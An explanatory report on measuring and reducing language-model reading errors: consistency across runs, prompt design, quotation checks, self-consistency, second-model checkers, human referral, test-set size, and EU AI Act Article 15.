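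Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Even the newest models often failed tasks they had completed in another run. The stated confidence of recent models, especially Claude, came closer to their average success rate. On GAIA, however, stated confidence did not become a better guide to which particular tasks had failed, which a reviewer would need to know.

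Most agents recovered well when the experimenters made tools fail or changed the format of data. Paraphrased instructions caused more trouble. The leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a customer-service agent has few valid actions, so a slight misunderstanding often leads to the right action anyway. On the open web, an agent that reads a request slightly differently may start with a different search and build every later step on the mistake. This is their interpretation, and the two tests also differ in many other ways.

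The robustness measure may miss some of the problem. It divides accuracy on paraphrased instructions by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1, so gains on some tasks can cancel out losses on others. The results also come from only two benchmarks, each run with one software setup.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly reliable, but point out that current agents are far from perfect accuracy. There is some progress. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, and the newest models broke far fewer rules in the customer-service tasks, where the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

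Repeated runs can also reveal failures that a single run misses. *Beyond accuracy* ran twelve models three times each on a medical assessment task, and several that looked excellent on one run failed outright on another. Mostly, they failed to complete the task, which a user would notice. A misreading that appears in one run out of three is harder to spot because the output looks complete each time.

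### One hundred thousand letters

Suppose a health service uses a model to sort 100,000 letters. The model misreads 1 percent of them, or 1,000. Reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors, which leaves 400. Before the service used the model, its staff sorted the letters and misread 2 percent, or 2,000. Reviewers caught the same share of those errors, which left 800.

On these invented figures, the model leaves 400 errors and people working without it leave 800, so rejecting the model because of its errors would double the number. But this advantage depends on how well reviewers check the model's work. If they trusted it so much that they caught only 20 percent of its errors, 800 would remain with the model too.

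The model's errors may also affect different people than staff errors do. For example, all 1,000 of the model's misreadings could come from one clinic that words its letters unusually, while staff errors are spread evenly across clinics.

| Letters | Misread by the model | Left after review | Misread by staff | Left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from the clinic with unusual wording | 1,000 | 400 | 20 | 8 |
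| 99,000 from other clinics | 0 | 0 | 1,980 | 792 |
| All 100,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 2,000 | 800 |

Patients of most clinics are better off with the model, but at the clinic with unusual wording, the chance that an error survives review rises from 0.8 to 40 percent per letter. A patient there who receives several letters will probably be affected by more than one error. The average error rate does not show this difference between clinics. If the unusual wording concerns when to stop a blood thinner, the 400 errors could also do more harm than 800 scattered ones, many of which might be trivial.

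Concentrated errors are at least easier to correct once someone finds the cause. The service can search for every letter with the same wording and fix them all, whereas finding 800 unrelated human errors would mean rereading every letter. A model that repeats an error is therefore most dangerous before anyone recognizes the pattern. That takes longer when review is split among many people, because each reviewer may see only a few cases and treat them as isolated slips.

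Whether a real office would gain from the change depends on how often its staff misread the same kind of document. Neither the Home Office trial nor the Veterans Affairs figures can show that rate.

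## Remedies and tests before deployment

A remedy can look successful if it reduces the errors being counted but causes others that nobody counts. For example, an instruction that Li and colleagues tested made DeepSeek R1 apply constraints that weren't there. To judge a remedy, an organization needs to know how many errors it removes, how many correct answers it makes wrong, and what it costs. Few studies report all three.

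### Prompt design

The easiest remedy is a better instruction. In February 2026 Jo, who develops InterviewMate, a product that coaches people during job interviews, tested several instructions on the car wash question for *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*. The main one was a template called STAR, which tells the model to write out the situation, task, action and result, in that order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the question 20 times with each version of the prompt.

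| Added to the prompt | Right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0 |
| Role and facts about the user, including the car's location | 6 |
| Role and STAR | 17 |
| Role, STAR and facts | 19 |
| Role, STAR, facts and further background | 20 |

Writing out the task helped much more than supplying the facts. With the role and STAR, the stated task was about the car in the 17 right answers and about the person in the three wrong ones. The differences between the last three rows are too small to mean much with 20 tries. The median time was 7.9 seconds for STAR answers and 4.6 for the bare question, but most of the delay came from the role, which took 7.6 seconds alone and didn't help.

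Jo's follow-up in March, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its reasoning mode off. The model was right in all 100 tries with the short STAR prompt. When Jo put the same template inside InterviewMate's working prompt, which has more than 60 lines, the model was right in none of 20 tries with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In a separate try, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk", went through the template, and ended by recommending driving. Answering early can't be the whole explanation, because Jo's scoring program found no mention of the need to bring the car in any of the 20 answers with the first profile, even after the recommendation. The working prompt also asked for short answers and told the model to play a job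 candidate, which left it little room to work through the template.

Each study tests one question on one Claude model. The March study didn't try Claude Sonnet 4.6 without the template, so the perfect score may be partly due to the newer model. Neither study included a version of the question where walking was the right answer, so a prompt that made the model always choose "drive" would have scored just as well. Even so, the score dropped enough inside the longer prompt to show that developers should test an instruction within the full prompt they will deploy.

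### More reasoning before answering

In the earlier experiments, reasoning sharply reduced the errors caused by random letters before a question and by garden-path sentences. Reasoning models also did better on medical questions whose familiar answer was missing. Reasoning helped little with damaged spelling and spacing, instructions spread over a conversation, problems placed among other unsolved problems, or overconfidence.

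Reasoning therefore seems to help most when the model has understood the question but its first answer is wrong. It helps less when the model starts from a misread question or an early guess, because the extra steps then build on the mistake. This interpretation is tentative because several of the studies compared different models instead of turning reasoning on and off in the same one.

### Quotations from the source

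A tool that quotes its source lets a reader check a claim without searching a long document. Ordinary software can also catch invented quotations, with almost no extra work, by confirming that the quoted words occur in the source. This check doesn't show whether the model understood the words. The protocol for *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, a planned study of medical notes, includes this check and treats mistakes about correctly quoted text as a separate problem.

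In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often quotations are enough to verify a claim. Fourteen models answered 222 synthetic clinical questions using four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and were told to attach a word-for-word quote to every claim. Another model judged whether the quotes supported the whole claim, then searched the same guideline sections for evidence the quotes had left out. The table gives the percentage of claims for six of the models.

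| Model | Has a matching quote | Quotes fully support it | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

Claude Opus 5's low figure mostly reflects incomplete quotes, not false claims. For example, the model recommended that a pregnant patient start low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks, but its quote didn't mention when to start. A clinician would have to either trust the timing or open the guideline to check it.

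Across all fourteen models, the judge found only two contradictions in about 7,000 claims with matching quotes. In another 408, or 6 percent, it found that the model had strengthened the quoted recommendation or applied it to a wider group. Peters and Chin-Yee found similar broadening in summaries of research. A busy reader could easily miss these changes, because the quote is real and on the right subject.

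The study measures how easily a reader can verify an answer, not whether the answer is correct, and it includes no comparison group of answers without quotes. Asking for evidence can also make answers worse. In *OmniTrace* (2026), one model's accuracy on questions about videos fell from 72.3 to 55.3 percent when the prompt asked for a citation after each sentence. That result may not carry over to text, but a developer should measure accuracy with and without the request for evidence.

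Models can also cite a passage because of a superficial match. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) tested this by pasting four words into passages otherwise unrelated to a claim. Depending on the dataset, 3 to 15 percent of the baseline model's cited sentences pointed to such a passage.

### Repeated answers

Asking a model the same question several times can expose unstable answers. If the answers differ, a person can review the case, or software can pick the most common answer. Neither method helps when the model makes the same mistake every time, as 33 of the 53 models did in ten tries at the car wash question.

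Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether reasoning makes this problem worse. The main comparison used two open Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, that can run with reasoning on or off. They answered 1,171 mathematics and exam questions eight times each. For every question with at least two wrong answers, Althoubi calculated the chance that two of them, picked at random, would match. If *n* answers are wrong and *n*ₐ of them give the particular wrong answer *a*, this chance is

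*C* = Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)].

Suppose five of the eight answers are wrong, and four of those five are the same. Then *C* is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0)/(5 × 4), or 0.6.

Turning on reasoning raised average *C* in all ten comparisons (two models on five benchmarks). For the smaller model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on one set of mathematics problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on a set of hard science questions. The models made fewer errors with reasoning on, but those errors were more likely to agree, so agreement became a weaker sign that an answer was right.

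On the same mathematics problems, taking the most common of eight answers still removed about a quarter of the errors that models made when they answered only once, both for reasoning models and for others. That is a modest gain for eight times as many answers, and it may be different for documents.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly is least effective at finding errors that the model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model repeats it in all 15 further samples. According to Althoubi, a detector that relies on disagreement between answers scored 0.46 on these errors and 0.88 on others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

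### A second model as checker

A second model can check an answer against its source, and it may make different mistakes from the first. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested this kind of checking on American court opinions and legal briefs. Each model received a passage, a citation and the text of the cited page or case, and had to decide whether the citation supported the passage. Verma created errors by replacing the cited case with an unrelated one or changing only the page number.

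Across fourteen model configurations, the checkers caught 93 to 100 percent of the unrelated cases, but only 37 to 61 percent of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52 to 83 percent in briefs. A wrong page from the right case usually concerns the same dispute, and the models often accepted that overlap as support. In about two-thirds of the errors GPT-5 missed, it wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that wasn't there.

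Verma then added stricter instructions telling the models to look for any quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on the right topic. The table gives results for wrong pages in court opinions, with false alarms as a percentage of valid citations.

| Checker | Errors caught | False alarms | Errors caught, stricter prompt | False alarms, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 48.5% | 15.6% | 66.3% | 22.6% |
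| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 11.9% | 77.9% | 36.4% |

High reasoning effort improved GPT-5.4 on both measures. The stricter prompt involved a trade-off between catching errors and avoiding false alarms, and Verma concluded that it made models more skeptical but not more selective. That is too harsh for most of them, because in court opinions the share of errors caught rose by more than the false alarm rate for 13 of the 14 configurations. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share of errors caught rose by 15 points and the false alarm rate by one. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the false alarm rate rose by more than the share of errors caught.

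False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose a law firm checks 1,000 citations, of which 50 point to the wrong page. At the rates above, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning would catch about 30 of the errors and wrongly flag about 124 good citations. With the stricter prompt, it would catch 37 and wrongly flag 185, adding about 60 needless checks to catch seven more errors. Verma didn't measure how long such checks take. The legal analysts who reviewed a sample disagreed with 12 to 16 percent of the labels, so some of the model's apparent mistakes may be correct answers.

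When GPT-5 failed to notice that a citation with a quotation gave the wrong page, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92 percent of the time. A simple text search would have caught many of these errors without a language model.

A checker can also give false reassurance. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) planted errors in a table of facts from ten documents and asked a model to check it. The model accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also accepted all 40 cells containing entries from the wrong row or column, and cited page numbers for them.

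Adding a reviewer model from another company may help catch errors, though the evidence is thin. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two fresh reviews by Opus found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Song also excluded one set of same-model reviews because its origin was doubtful, and could not verify the other same-model reviews against raw output.

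Two models can also do the same work separately, so that a person needs to resolve only their disagreements. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a review, describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus extracted data from studies. Accuracy was 94 percent where they agreed, compared with about 80 percent for single models. The 94 percent excludes the items on which the models disagreed, which tend to be harder, and a person who reviewed only those items would miss the 6 percent of agreed answers that were wrong.

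Kim and colleagues found that accurate models tend to give the same wrong answers, and AI judges have a similar problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models, even at high effort, repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different type of AI judge.

### Passing uncertain cases to a person

Referral saves work only if the system can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. *End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning* describes a system that used small language models to extract data about stroke patients from emergency department records. Its figures are unusually complete because clinicians also checked records that the system had not flagged.

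| Records reviewed | Number | With at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by a text-similarity check | 93 | 58 (62%) |
| Flagged by a backup procedure | 14 | 11 (79%) |
| Random sample of unflagged records | 182 | 7 (4%) |

Clinicians found errors in 69 of the 107 flagged records, but far more records were unflagged. The 289 reviewed records were 24.8 percent of the total, which implies about 1,165 records, nearly 1,060 of them unflagged. If 4 percent of those contained an error, about 40 faulty records had no flag. The flags therefore caught roughly 63 percent of the faulty records, though the sample is so small that the true share could be anywhere from about 45 to 80 percent. To find that share, clinicians had to read only 9 percent of the records.

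Some claims about saved work depend on knowledge a reviewer wouldn't have. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) reports that 76 percent of a system's checks on application forms required no human intervention. That 76 percent consists of checks that were either correct or obviously wrong. An official can't skip the correct ones without knowing in advance which they are.

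An organization also has to measure what its reviewers do with the cases they receive. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends counting four outcomes separately: errors the reviewer corrects, errors the reviewer accepts, correct outputs the reviewer needlessly changes, and unclear cases that go to someone else. Accepted errors don't show up in ordinary records. To count them, the organization has to recheck a sample of approved cases or plant known errors.

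### A test set from working documents

Public benchmarks can't show how a system will read a particular office's documents, and a random sample of those documents may contain few examples of a known weakness. A tester can create more examples by altering real documents. For instance, a health service could alter real letters to test whether a system correctly reports if a letter tells a patient to stop or continue taking warfarin.

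| Version | Text of the letter | Correct answer | Weakness it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Stop taking warfarin on Monday. | Stop | Ordinary errors |
| Rewording | Take your last warfarin tablet on Sunday. | Stop | Dependence on familiar wording |
| Irrelevant text | Stop taking warfarin on Monday. Keep taking your blood pressure tablets. | Stop | Distraction by nearby text |
| Minimal pair | Do not stop taking warfarin on Monday. | Continue | Ignoring the decisive words |

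A system that always answers "stop" passes the first three versions and fails only the last, so it would get a perfect score on a test without minimal pairs. A system that looks for the word "stop" passes the original and the irrelevant text but fails the other two. Someone who knows the documents has to confirm the correct answer for every altered version, because a careless edit can change the meaning or make the text unclear.

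The test should use the same full prompt, model and reasoning setting as the deployed system. The tester should run each document several times and record which answers changed between runs, as well as the average score. The operator must repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

### How many documents to test

If a system misreads a share *p* of documents and its errors are independent, the chance that it makes no errors on *n* documents is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After an error-free test, the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5 percent:

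(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*.

| Documents tested, with no errors | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An error-free test of 300 letters still allows a true error rate of about 1 percent, or about 1,000 misreadings in 100,000 letters. To rule out a rate of 0.1 percent, the service would need about 3,000 letters without an error. If it found one error in the 300, the highest plausible rate would rise to about 1.6 percent.

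Published checks are often much smaller than this. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts confirmed all 24 randomly chosen items from a model's output and 35 of the 40 items with the lowest model confidence. The error rate in the low-confidence group was 12.5 percent, but with only 24 items, the rate in the random group could plausibly have been almost as high. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) reports no errors in 60 audited fields that software had accepted because several systems agreed on them. The final reviewer made no corrections to more than 12,000 fields in that project, and if the true error rate among those fields were 4.9 percent, about 600 would be wrong.

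The formula assumes that the test documents are independent and represent the documents the system will receive. If a test uses ten altered versions of each of 300 letters, the resulting 3,000 texts are not independent. Results on letters from one clinic are also weak evidence of how the system will perform at another clinic that uses different wording.

Even a random sample can miss a rare weakness. Suppose a certain wording appears in one letter in 1,000, and a system misreads every letter that contains it. A random sample of 300 letters would include no such letter about 74 percent of the time. The service therefore needs a random sample to estimate the overall error rate and a separate set of altered letters to look for particular failures. It shouldn't combine the two scores, because the altered letters are deliberately harder than ordinary ones.

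### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems.

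The article sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require testing with rewordings or minimal pairs. A provider could therefore state an overall accuracy that hides brittle failures, though it would be hard to show consistent performance without testing for them.

An amending law postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now apply from December 2, 2027, for uses listed in the Act, which include recruitment, access to public benefits and the examination of asylum claims, and from August 2, 2028, for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Under Article 6, a tool for one of the listed uses can fall outside the high-risk category if it only prepares material for an assessment and poses no significant risk. A provider might argue that this exempts a tool that summarizes asylum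 interviews, even though a misreading in the summary could affect the decision.
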